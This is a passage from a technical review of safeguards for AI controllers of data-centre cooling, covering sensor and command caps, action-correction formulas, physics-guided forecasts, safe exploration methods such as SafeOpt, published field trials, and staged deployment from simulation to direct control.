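Another weakness is that the forecast covers only fifteen minutes, so an action could pass every check and still start a slow rise in temperature that reaches the limit half an hour later. The controller can respond every five minutes, so this is dangerous mainly when the plant can't reverse the rise in time. Starting another chiller may take longer than the warning allows, although in the trials hand-written rules decided whether to start one.

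### Limiting the command, the reading or both

The disagreement between water sensors described earlier shows why it matters which number a limit applies to. The AI controller set the chillers to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read 45 °F, its upper limit. The action limits did not prevent this, but the operator could have capped the setpoint at 45 °F as well. The table gives the true water temperature if one sensor is wrong by 2 °F and the controller runs the water as warm as its limits allow:

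| Faulty sensor | Command capped at 45 °F | Main reading capped at 45 °F | Both capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads high | 43 °F | 45 °F | 43 °F |
| Main sensor reads low | 45 °F | 47 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller sensor reads low | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Main sensor reads high | 45 °F | 43 °F | 43 °F |

Either of the first two faults would produce the readings seen in the trial, and the controller could not tell them apart. Capping both numbers keeps the true temperature at or below 45 °F in all four cases, but makes the water colder than necessary in two of them.

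Starting with both caps is therefore better than starting with either one alone. The caps still fail if both sensors are wrong in the same direction. A persistent gap between two sensors is a reason to check them against a third. Once someone confirms that the chiller sensor reads high, the operator can raise the command cap to 47 °F and recover the saving.

Recalibrating a sensor can then cause a breach or reveal one. If a technician corrects the chiller sensor, a previously harmless command of 47 °F now produces water at 47 °F. The networks learned from data with the old offset, so they may still forecast a main reading of 45 °F. Their forecasts may also be close together, which would keep σ small. If the technician corrects the main sensor instead, its reading jumps from 45 °F to 47 °F although the water temperature hasn't changed, so a breach that has been going on for some time looks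 new.

Luo and colleagues show a jump of this kind after the chiller sensors were recalibrated. They retrained the model every day on all the data so far, but a month of operation gives about 10,000 examples and each day adds only about 300, so after one day at the new calibration only about 3% of a month's examples would reflect it. The model might adapt sooner because it also takes current sensor readings as inputs, but nobody should rely on that. It would be safer to return control to the rule-based sequence before recalibrating, then measure the new offset, correct the old readings by that amount and retrain the model. The operator also has to lower any cap that was raised because of the old offset.

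### Correcting an unsafe action

The trials' method needs a list of actions to check, but many learning systems produce a single action. For these, the software can make the smallest change to an unsafe action that makes it safe. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a fast way to do this in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, and data-centre cooling was one of the intended uses.

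Their method assumes that, over one short step, each setting changes the reading in a straight line:

next reading ≈ current reading + g · a

Here a is the list of settings in the proposed action, and g lists how much the reading changes per unit of each one. A small neural network works out g from the current state of the plant, so the slopes can differ between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. If the predicted reading exceeds the limit C, the software calculates

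λ = (current reading + g · a − C) / (g · g)

and replaces the action with a − λg. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is zero and the action stays as it is.

Suppose the warmest server intake is at 24.0 °C and the limit is 24.7 °C. The AI controller proposes to raise the supply air temperature by 1 °C and slow the fans by 10 percentage points. Each degree of supply air adds 0.8 °C at the intake, and each 10-point increase in fan speed removes 0.4 °C. The predicted intake temperature is therefore 24.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 25.2 °C, which is 0.5 °C over the limit. With fan speed measured in units of 10 points, g = (0.8, −0.4), so g · g = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Subtracting λg from the proposed action gives a corrected action that raises the supply air by 0.5 °C and slows the fans by 7.5 points, which brings the predicted temperature down to 24.7 °C.

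Which change is smallest depends on the units. If the software counted fan speed in single percentage points, the same formula would raise the supply air by about 0.38 °C and leave the fan change almost the same. Both results satisfy the limit but use different amounts of energy, and the formula does not include energy, so an engineer has to choose the scales deliberately. The filter in the Luo trials avoids this problem because it compares the energy forecasts of all the actions that pass.

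The simple formula also works only if no more than one limit needs a correction at a time. In a plant with dozens of limits, a change that lowers the air temperature could push a pump past its maximum flow. Dalal and colleagues note that a general optimisation program can handle several limits together, but it requires more computation. Both versions make continuous adjustments, whereas a chiller is either on or off, so separate rules have to decide how many machines run. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (2021) applies a similar correction to a limit on power. It leaves an action unchanged if the chillers' predicted power is under a cap, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings the power under the cap.

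Dalal and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to avoid walls. Across ten training runs of each task, the method never broke a limit. The usual alternative, which subtracts reward for unsafe behaviour, often failed whatever safety margin the researchers chose, because a learning system has to break a limit repeatedly before it learns from the penalty to stop.

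The zero doesn't cover an earlier stage, in which Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task to train the network that works out g, ending an episode whenever it broke a limit. An operator can't let random actions break the real limits of a live hall. Dalal and colleagues suggest a lower temperature cap, with a backup controller that takes over when the hall reaches it. They also began corrections before the true boundary, at a tenth of the way in from each wall in the ball tasks, because a moving object can't stop at once. A hall that is already warming needs a similar buffer.

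*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) says that corrections of this kind can guarantee hard limits, while penalties can only encourage compliance. But it adds that the guarantee may fail in a real system, because the model differs from the plant and loads are uncertain.

### Using physics to forecast the temperature

A straight-line model has a particular weakness in a data hall. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the balance between heat entering and leaving the air. When the hall has settled and its air is well mixed, this gives

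hall temperature = supply temperature + k × heat load / airflow

where k is a constant for the hall. Halving the airflow doubles the temperature rise. Suppose the air warms by 10 °C at full airflow. A straight line that matches the curve at full airflow gives these forecasts for lower settings:

| Airflow | Temperature rise from the formula | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5 °C | 10.5 °C |
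| 80% | 12.5 °C | 12.0 °C |
| 50% | 20.0 °C | 15.0 °C |

The straight-line estimate of temperature is always too low, which is the dangerous direction. The error is negligible for a small change but reaches 5 °C for a large one. Limiting the size of each change therefore makes a straight-line correction much safer, provided the software recalculates the slopes at every step.

Wang and colleagues replace the straight line with the physical formula and search for the smallest change to an action that keeps the forecast below the limit. Because the formula's shape is already known, they can fit it to logs from normal, safe operation and still predict what would happen at unsafe temperatures. In their experiments, an ordinary neural network needed examples of unsafe operation to make these predictions. They also first train the learning system to copy the existing controller, which reduces the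 number of unsafe actions that need correcting.

Researchers compared this physics-guided method with penalties alone in a simulated data centre. A system that learned from penalties broke its 32 °C limit up to about 1,000 times in 50 simulated days, or on roughly a fifth of its decisions. Some readings were more than 15 °C over the limit, although the target temperature was 21 °C. The physics-guided version reduced breaches by 94.5–99%. If there were 1,000 breaches to begin with, 10 to 55 would remain, so the hall would also need an independent protection system.

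Wang and colleagues also report savings of 18–26.6% of the data centre's total power, including the servers. These results are simulated and probably depend heavily on how the simulator models server fans. In one of their tests, most of the servers' savings came from fans that slowed down in cooler air, and not all real servers have fans that do this.

The formula can also be wrong because it assumes well-mixed air, and warm air that leaks into a cold aisle can heat some intakes much more than the average. To account for uneven temperatures, Wang and colleagues simplify a detailed airflow simulation by describing the hall as a combination of a few typical temperature patterns. The simplified version runs fast enough to check each action, and in simulation the controller still saved 14% compared with conventional control.

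A model also goes out of date as equipment changes. In *Phyllis*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2023) address how to adapt the controller quickly while it keeps to its temperature limits. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes fitting better models of the fans, pumps and towers to data that a controller gathers under physics-based corrections.

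### Lyapunov methods

The methods described so far check whether the next few readings stay within a limit. A Lyapunov method is meant to show that the plant will stay in a safe region indefinitely. It uses a function that is zero at a desired condition and grows as the plant moves away from it. For a hall that should run at 23 °C, a simple choice is V = (T − 23)², where T is the hall's temperature in °C. If the hall starts at 24 °C, V is 1. A controller that takes only actions that do not increase V will then keep the hall between 22 °C and 24 °C for as long as it can find such actions.

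A check on one step also covers every later step, so the controller needs no long forecast. However, it is hard to find a function V for which a suitable action always exists. A sudden rise in server load could warm the hall from 24 °C to 24.5 °C whatever the controller does, so the proof has to include a worst case for the load. Temperature alone also describes a real plant poorly, since warm water in the pipes can heat the hall later even if V is small now.

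Dalal and colleagues discuss an earlier Lyapunov method that guaranteed safe exploration under certain conditions. It required knowledge of the particular system and assumed a bound on how sharply the model's output could change with its input. A neural network may not satisfy such a bound in any useful way. *Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Energy Management* describes a method that first repairs unsafe plans for a small power grid, then trains the controller under a Lyapunov condition.

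Ullah and colleagues identify one Lyapunov-based method for data centres. It measures compliance at each rack, which is closer to what the servers need than assuming a uniform temperature. But in their comparison of what earlier research covers, they list no tests beyond simulation for this group of methods, which includes the work of Wang and colleagues.

### Results from real data centres

There is much less evidence from real data centres. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. Its software keeps a library of trained controllers and tests each proposed action in a digital twin, a model of the plant that is continually updated with sensor data. It replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, chooses the best result, and can ask an engineer to approve it. The engineer could catch a mistake that the twin did not detect,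 but may miss it too if they see only the twin's forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09% in case studies on a real data-centre cooling system, with no breach of service agreements. That description does not make clear whether they controlled the plant directly or ran tests on a model of it, so the result is weaker evidence than a clearly described live trial.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 2,000-hour test of a physics-informed controller in a working data centre. The researchers trained the controller on operating records rather than in a simulator, because simulators of cooling systems are hard to calibrate and still differ substantially from the real plant. The controller cut cooling energy use by 14–21%, and the researchers report no breaches of its limits.

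This is stronger evidence for data centres than any of the simulated results, though it comes from the team that built the system. The run is also short for testing a hard limit. If breaches occur independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 13 breaches a year.

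## How a controller explores inside its limits

The software that checks an AI controller's actions relies on forecasts, and good forecasts need data on how the plant responds to different settings. Records from a plant run by fixed rules contain little of this data, so the controller may have to explore, which means trying settings with uncertain effects and learning from the results.

### Why operating records are not enough

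In a hypothetical hall, every extra 10 percentage points of server load warms the air by 1 °C, and every extra 10 points of fan speed cools it by 1 °C. The rule-based sequence speeds up the fans by 10 points whenever the load rises by 10 points, so the air stays at 24 °C. A model that always predicted 24 °C would match years of records perfectly without using fan speed. According to this model, slower fans would save energy without warming the air. If a controller relied on it and slowed the fans by 20 points, the hall would warm to 26 °C.

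A short test would separate the effect of the fans from that of the load, which more records of the same kind wouldn't do because load and fan speed always move together in them. If the fans run 5 points faster than usual for a while and then 5 points slower, at the same load, the temperature differs by 1 °C between the two periods, and only the fans can have caused it. Real records usually contain some accidental variation like this, because engineers change settings and fast control loops overshoot, but it may be too small or too rare to learn much from.

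Tight limits make such tests slow, because halving the permitted change quadruples the time needed to measure an effect with the same precision. Suppose temperature readings vary randomly by about 0.3 °C, and the operator wants to know the effect of a 10-point fan change to within about 0.1 °C. This takes about 36 independent readings if the fans may move 5 points either way, or 6 hours at one reading every ten minutes. If they may move only 2 points, it takes 225 readings, or more than 37 hours.

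### Google's server-floor experiment

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning system that ran the cooling of a live Google server floor after a few hours of exploration. The floor had dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a valve that controls the flow of chilled water. Every unit had its own local control loop, which kept the air leaving the unit a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. Lazic and colleagues point out that a model trained on records from these units could learn only that fixed difference, and not the effects of the fans and valves.

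For three hours, the software instead moved every fan and valve at random. Every 30 seconds it calculated

next setting = current setting + random change

where the random change was equally likely to take any value between −Δ and +Δ. If the result fell outside a permitted range, the software used the nearest end of the range. The team based the ranges on past operation, and capped each change because large jumps may wear out the equipment. They don't give numerical values for these bounds in the text. For a site without suitable records, they suggest starting with a conservative range and gradually expanding it.

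Both bounds are necessary, because small random changes add up. With a Δ of 2 percentage points, a fan with no range limit would typically be about 13 points from its starting speed after an hour. Moving the units independently also reduces the test's effect on the hall as a whole. Across 50 units, the average fan speed would vary about a seventh as much as the speed of each fan. A rack that gets its air from six nearby units has less protection, since their average speed would vary about 40% as much as a single fan's.

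These bounds all limit the controller's actions, and they don't guarantee that every server stays cool. In the published reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. An operator repeating the test should monitor them and stop the test if any server intake gets close to its temperature limit.

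The team then fitted a linear model that predicts each sensor's reading from nearby readings and settings over the previous two and a half minutes. Three hours of data contain only 360 time steps, but similar parts of the floor share the same coefficients, so each step provides many examples. A predictive controller used this model to choose new settings every 30 seconds.

To test the value of exploration, the team trained two other models. One learned from a week of ordinary records, which is 56 times as much data. The other learned from three hours in which the controller always chose what looked best at the time, within a safe range. Each model then ran the floor for about a day. The table shows the average cost of fan power and water in the units of the controller's own cost formula, for periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets:

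| Entering water and server load | Random exploration | Ordinary records | Always the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C, load up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C, load up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C, load above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C, load above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The model trained on ordinary records cost 3–12% more to run than the one trained on random exploration, depending on the conditions, and kept less of the floor close to its targets. The best-guess model cost 18–31% more. A controller that always follows its current model may never try the settings that would show the model is wrong, so operating inside a new envelope does not by itself produce good data about it. However, each model ran for only one day, and the conditions within each row could still differ.

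The team also compared one day of data from their controller with a week of data from the existing local loops. With the same temperature target, the controller's dollar cost was 6% lower. It was 9.3% lower when the controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly and could run slightly closer to its limits. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from coordinating the units rather than from running closer to the limits. The local loops were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was light.

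Later work sometimes cites a larger figure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that the experiment cut costs by 17.9%, which matches the fall from 142.2 to 116.7 in the result of the controller's cost formula. That formula only approximates the real cost, so the dollar figures are more useful to an operator.

Three hours of exploration cover only the weather and load during that time. Lazic and colleagues kept updating the model during normal control, but only with readings it had predicted badly, so that data from long steady periods would not outweigh the exploration data. They note that rare conditions or gradual drift might require more exploration, but they did not study this.

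### Learning from records alone

Some teams avoid making random changes in a live data hall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a controller that learned using models fitted to data from a test facility, because trial and error on real equipment might overheat servers and shut them down.

One controller learned from operating records alone and ran for more than 2,000 hours without a reported breach. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it from January to December 2024 in two server rooms that host a video-sharing site at a large commercial data centre in China. They had about 20 months of records for one room and 15 months for the other, at five-minute intervals.

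The main danger with this approach is that the controller may choose an action only because its forecast is optimistic and the records contain no data to correct it. Zhan and colleagues train the controller to choose actions it predicts will be efficient, and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the recorded action. The penalty keeps the controller near settings the plant has already used.

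The model also includes some physics. It represents sensors and cooling units as a network in which each sensor connects to nearby sensors and to the units that affect it. One part of the model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another predicts the same change in reverse. Training penalises any disagreement between the two. In a small test room with 22 servers, the controller used more energy without this consistency check.

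Training enforced the cold aisles' 25 °C limit only through a penalty, so staying within it also depended on precautions during deployment. The team tested the models on recorded data and inspected their proposed actions before letting them control equipment. They also averaged each command with the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps, but it means a change takes 20 minutes to reach full effect, which could be too slow if cooling fails.

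The data centre's operator at first let the AI control only four cooling units in each room and left the others under their usual local control. After the team showed that this worked, the operator allowed six units and then all of them. This is a rare published example of a site widening an AI controller's authority in steps, although the operator only added units and did not change the temperature limit.

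| Units under AI control | Test dates | Saving in room A | Saving in room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | September | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in room A, 10 in room B) | October–November | 21% | 20% |

The savings are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. All the percentages appear to use two days of local control in May as the baseline, so some of the later improvement could be seasonal. The results for full control come from runs of 24 hours in room A and about 55 hours in room B. Shorter tests at matched times of day also showed larger savings with more units, which makes it more likely that at least part of the increase is real.

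The 14–21% range leaves out the chillers, pumps and towers. In room A, the air-cooling units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' energy use to 3.4%, a saving of about 1% of the servers' energy. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which saved fan power but could have shifted work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps' speed or the water temperature when the AI took over, but neither measures the chillers' power directly.

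In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the AI than under local control, so the controller made its savings without using any of the temperature margin. Most of Google's saving seems to have come the same way. An operator may therefore do better to give the controller more equipment to coordinate before raising the temperature limit.

Other methods did less well in the test room, where the team lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of them saved energy but did poorly at keeping to the temperature limit. One was conservative Q-learning, which is also designed to learn from records. Training on safe records is evidently not enough to make a controller safe, and the details of the method matter.

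These results seem to conflict with the experience of Luo and colleagues, who discarded their old logs, but Zhan and colleagues had more than a year of data, built physical structure into the model and kept the controller close to recorded actions. This approach may be enough to find better combinations of familiar settings, but the results are weaker evidence about settings outside the recorded range. Zhan and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since the company that supported the live experiments helped fund the work and employed four of them.

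### Widening the range in proven steps

Somebody has to decide how far a controller may go beyond the settings that the plant has already tried. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with a method called SafeOpt. SafeOpt starts with settings known to be safe and adds a new one only if a bound on how fast the outcome can change proves that the new one is safe too.

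For a hall with a maximum temperature, the test is

U(x) + L × |x′ − x| ≤ limit

where x is a setting already known to be safe, x′ is the proposed new one, and U(x) is an upper bound on the temperature at x. L is the most that the temperature can change for each unit of change in the setting, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses the mirror image of this test, for quantities that must stay above a threshold.

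The upper bound usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. The uncertainty is small near settings the plant has tried and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimate, much as the filter in the DeepMind and Trane trials did. The multiple has to be large enough that, with a probability the user chooses, the bounds hold for all settings and all tests at once.

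Suppose the hard limit is 27 °C and the hall has run with a supply-air setpoint of 22 °C, where the upper bound on the warmest intake is 24.4 °C. If the intake can warm by at most 1.2 °C for each degree on the setpoint, the highest permitted setpoint is

22 + (27 − 24.4) / 1.2 ≈ 24.2 °C

The controller then tries 24 °C, and the readings give an upper bound of 26.1 °C there. The new edge is

24 + (27 − 26.1) / 1.2 = 24.75 °C

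The first calculation extended the range by about 2.2 °C, but the second adds less than 0.6 °C because the hall is now closer to its limit. If the upper bound kept rising by 0.85 °C per degree of setpoint, as it did between 22 °C and 24 °C, it would reach 27 °C at a setpoint of about 25.1 °C. Each test at the edge of the range would close about 70% of the remaining gap to that setpoint, so most of the benefit would come from the first two or three tests.

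SafeOpt also chooses which setting to test next, picking the most uncertain of those that might be best or might extend the safe range. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that this rule expands the range in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. In a data hall, the method might take days to show that faster fans are safe, even though they would only waste energy. An operator could avoid this by allowing tests only in directions that might save energy.

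SafeOpt is also hard to apply to a whole plant. It normally works through a list of possible combinations of settings, and twelve settings with only ten values each would give a trillion combinations. A rate of change is little help in predicting the effect of switching a chiller off. SafeOpt is therefore most useful for one or two continuous settings, such as supply temperature and fan speed.

### When the proof fails

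The proof depends on L being high enough. If the intake warmed by 1.8 °C per degree above a setpoint of 24 °C, it could reach 26.1 + 0.75 × 1.8 = 27.45 °C at the new edge, even though that setting had passed the safety calculation. This could happen if a water valve were already fully open and could not provide any more cooling.

A test in normal conditions can easily give the wrong rate, as fan speed shows. In the earlier example of a hall whose air warms by 10 °C at full airflow, removing one percentage point of airflow adds about 0.1 °C at full airflow but about 0.4 °C at half airflow. A value of L measured at full airflow would therefore be a quarter of the correct value at half airflow. An engineer needs the steepest rate anywhere in the range the controller might reach, but using that rate from the start makes the early steps a quarter of the size.

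Tests can't prove that L is high enough, because readings may change faster at settings that nobody has tried. They can only show that L is too low, when a reading changes faster than L. The value therefore has to come partly from knowledge of the equipment, and the operator should stop the expansion as soon as the rate of change in any test comes close to L.

Changes in weather and server load cause a different kind of failure. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe SafeOpt's target as a fixed but unknown function, but a hall's temperature at a given setpoint varies with weather and load. A setting that was safe on a cool night could therefore become unsafe on a hot afternoon, even if the controller doesn't change it.

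One remedy is to treat the conditions as extra inputs, each with its own maximum rate. Suppose both tests in the example took place at 60% server load, and every extra 10 points of load can warm the intake by at most 0.4 °C. If a cooler setpoint never makes the intake warmer, the highest permitted setpoints are:

| Server load | Highest permitted setpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% | 24.75 °C |
| 80% | about 24.1 °C |
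| 90% | about 23.2 °C |

At 90% load, the test at 24 °C is no longer enough to show that even 24 °C is safe, because the upper bound there rises to 26.1 + 1.2 = 27.3 °C. The calculation must use the test at 22 °C instead. The permitted range must therefore shrink automatically as conditions diverge from those tested, and grow again only after tests in the new conditions.

The hall also needs time to settle before a reading is usable. If the intake temperature completes only 63% of its eventual rise in the first 20 minutes after the move from 22 °C to 24 °C, a bound calculated at that point would be about 25.5 °C instead of 26.1 °C, and would allow a setpoint of nearly 25.3 °C. At that setpoint, the upper bound would eventually reach about 27.2 °C, above the hard limit, if it kept rising at 0.85 °C per degree of setpoint increase.

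The statistical bound can fail as well. It requires a limit on how complicated the unknown function is, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can rarely derive this limit from what they know about a real system. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a rule of thumb instead, which voids the theoretical guarantee. Rigorous bounds can be so wide that they prevent any exploration.

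Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends on a correct L but not on a limit on complexity. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) instead drops L and relies on the statistical model alone. For a data hall, the version that keeps L looks easier to defend, because engineers can compare L, a rate in degrees per degree, with the physics of the plant. Fiedler and colleagues list applications including robots, controller tuning and deep brain stimulation, so the case for using the method in data-centre cooling still rests on theory.

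### Limiting losses against the existing rules

A different approach is to compare the AI controller with the rule-based sequence it replaces. If the rules have kept the hall safe for years, the operator can require that the AI never does much worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, express this requirement as

J_h ≤ (1 + λ) × J†_h + h × b

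Here h is the number of decisions so far, J_h is the total cost accumulated under the AI controller, and J†_h is the total that would have accumulated under the existing rules in the same conditions. The operator chooses λ and b. The cost measures whatever needs to be prevented, such as overheating, while the controller pursues energy savings separately.

Many earlier methods keep the cost within bounds only on average, so good days can offset a bad one early in training. This inequality has to hold after every decision, from the first day. It also allows for the weather, unlike a fixed range of setpoints, because a hot afternoon raises the cost under the existing rules too.

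Suppose the penalty for each five-minute decision is the number of degrees by which the warmest intake exceeds 25 °C. If the existing rules accumulate a total penalty of 20 over a day of 288 decisions, then with λ = 0.1 and b = 0.01 the AI controller's total may not exceed 1.1 × 20 + 288 × 0.01 = 24.88.

The software can't observe what the existing rules would have done to the hall, because the AI is in charge. But it can calculate which setpoint the rules would choose now, and limit how far the AI departs from it. Yang and colleagues derive this limit from known maximum rates at which costs and the plant's state can change. They also assume that the effect of a disturbance stays within a known bound once the rules are back in control.

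If the remaining allowance is 0.6 and each degree of departure from the rules' choice could add at most 0.4 to the total cost, the AI may depart by 1.5 °C. When the rules would choose 22 °C and the AI proposes 25 °C, the software uses 23.5 °C. The method shares SafeOpt's main weakness, because it permits too large a departure if the maximum rate is set too low.

A limit on the total also does little to prevent a single dangerous reading. In the illustration, an AI controller that had matched the rules all day would have an allowance of 4.88 left for its last decision, enough to permit one reading of almost 30 °C and still satisfy the inequality. The hall would need a separate hard limit of 27 °C on every reading. Yang and colleagues treat keeping a system out of forbidden states as a different problem. They use data-centre cooling as a motivating example, but ran their experiments on computing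 workloads scheduled to reduce carbon emissions.

An operator who used this method could loosen the envelope by raising λ or b. The allowance from b is the same every day, at 2.88 in the illustration. The allowance from λ grows with the cost of the existing rules, from 0.2 on a mild day, when that cost is 2, to 6 on a hot day, when it is 60. Raising λ therefore gives the controller the most freedom on hot days, when the hall has the least margin, so it would be safer to raise b first.

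## The stages from simulation to direct control

An AI controller can make its first mistakes in a model of the plant, long before it touches a real chiller. Engineers can then bring it closer to the real plant in stages:

| Stage | Source of the sensor data | What happens to the controller's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model of the plant | The model responds to them |
| Test rig | A small physical system | The rig carries them out |
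| Shadow mode | The live plant | Software only logs them |
| Advisory mode | The live plant | People decide whether to carry them out |
| Direct control of a small part | The live plant | Some of the plant carries them out without approval |
| Wider direct control | The live plant | Most or all of the plant does so |

A team from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published a four-phase plan that includes most of these stages (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025, *LC-Opt*). They would train the controller and build its safety checks in simulation, test it on a small liquid-cooling rig, run it in shadow mode at a real data centre, and then give it limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment. The plan has no advisory mode. All the team's results come from simulation, and they describe the rig as the next phase.

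The companies that have reached direct control went through fewer stages. Google started with advisory mode, and Meta describes going from a simulator to direct control of a single setpoint.

### Simulation

Simulation is the one stage where a controller can overheat servers without harming anything, so it is the best place to weed out bad designs. Naug and colleagues simulated a small version of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, with five cabinets of servers. They compared fixed rules with several learned controllers:

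| Controller | Time servers spent between 20 °C and 40 °C | Average cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 77% | 237 kW |
| Learned control of coolant temperature and flow, with rules for the towers | 65% | 218 kW |
| Learned control of coolant, valves and towers | 96% | 207 kW |
| The same design with a different learning algorithm | 84% | 225 kW |

The controller in the second row used less energy than the rules but kept the servers in range less of the time, so a team that looked only at power would have chosen it. Changing the learning algorithm cut the full design's saving from 13% to 5%. The team also tried the best controller on larger simulated plants without retraining it. Compared with the rules, it cut the towers' power use by 20% in a plant with 25 cabinets but raised it by 2% in one with 15.

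These comparisons are more useful than the absolute numbers, because time out of range includes servers that are too cold as well as too hot, and only the hot ones are in danger. Naug and colleagues also say they have yet to test other weather conditions and AI workloads.

A simulation also cannot show anything that its model leaves out. Meta (2022) checked its simulator against 24 random dates in 2021 and found an average error of 1.3 °F (0.7 °C) in the supply air temperature. That is a good result for a whole building, but the error is almost as large as the 0.8 °C allowed for nearly all forecast errors in the earlier margin calculation. If the ordinary rules were running the site on those dates, the check also provides little evidence of the simulator's accuracy at settings those rules never produce.

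DCVerse, which tests each proposed action in a digital twin, has the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues measured its energy saving of up to 4.09% in the twin, not on the live plant. They calibrated the twin with past records from a real data centre, and its average error was 1.9% for the cooling plant's total power and 1.1% for the chillers.

An error of 1.9% could undermine a saving of 4.09% if it depends on the settings, whereas an error that affects both controllers equally drops out of the comparison. A controller that adjusted only the hall's air temperature and fans saved 3.08%. Running the chilled water colder as well saved another percentage point, because it reduced the pumps' power by more than it increased the chillers' power. If the chillers used 60% of the plant's power and the twin underestimated their power with colder water by just 1.7%, that extra point would disappear.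 The existing rules usually kept the water warmer, so the records may contain few examples that would expose such an error.

A digital twin can't independently check the actions of controllers that learned in it. If a fault in the twin makes an unsafe setting look safe, the controller may learn to choose that setting, and the check will then approve it. The twin can catch a controller that has learned badly, but an independent check needs a different model or limits that don't rely on a forecast.

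### Test rig

A test rig adds the problems of real equipment, such as sticking valves, noisy sensors and delayed commands. Naug and colleagues want to use theirs to check the digital twin as well as the controller. Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, for example by stopping a pump or disconnecting a sensor, which few operators would allow in a hall full of customers' servers.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues could use a small test room to rule out two methods that were poor at staying within the temperature limit, without trying them on the commercial site.

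However, a rig is a poor guide to how quickly a larger site will respond. Water moving at 1.5 metres a second takes 20 seconds to travel through 30 metres of pipe, but 200 seconds through 300 metres. A controller trained on the rig's quick responses might detect no early change at the larger site and keep increasing the cooling until far too much cold water was on its way. A small rig also has few machines that can interfere with one another. After this stage, the controller has still not been tested with the real site's sensors, operators or full-sized plant.

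### Shadow mode

Shadow mode connects the controller to the site's live data. Engineers may discover that a sensor stops reporting every night, that a flow reading is in the wrong units, or that the controller takes seven minutes to make a decision that is due every five minutes. They can also count how often its choices would have broken an action limit, and show the strangest choices to the operators.

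Naug and colleagues expect this stage to let operators verify the controller's performance without risk. Operators can verify its decisions but not their effects, because the rule-based sequence still controls the plant.

Suppose the rules hold the supply air at 22 °C, and the AI controller proposes raising the current setpoint by 0.5 °C at every decision. In shadow mode, the rules always return the setpoint to 22 °C, so a month of logs would show the same harmless-looking proposal of 22.5 °C each time. Under direct control, each increase would add to the last, and the sixth decision would take the setpoint to 25 °C.

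Shadow mode also can't show whether the controller would swing the plant back and forth, since those swings occur only when the controller reacts to its own earlier actions. Engineers can compare its forecasts with real readings only when it chooses nearly the same settings as the rules. Any saving recorded in the log is therefore mostly the controller's own prediction.

A simulator can fill part of the gap. Engineers can start it from a logged state and let the controller make decisions for several simulated hours, which would reveal the drift to 25 °C. But the result is only as accurate as the simulator. By the end of shadow mode, engineers have tested the controller's data supply, but not the plant's response or the route commands take to the equipment.

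### Google's recommendations

Google's system at first made recommendations. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a group of neural networks trained on past sensor data to predict a site's average future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a recommendation would break a limit.

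Evans and Gao report that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40% in tests at a live data centre, although they also write "up to 40 percent" in the same post. Once electrical losses and other overheads are included, this was a 15% cut in the site's total overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.25, that would reduce the total electricity bill by 3%.

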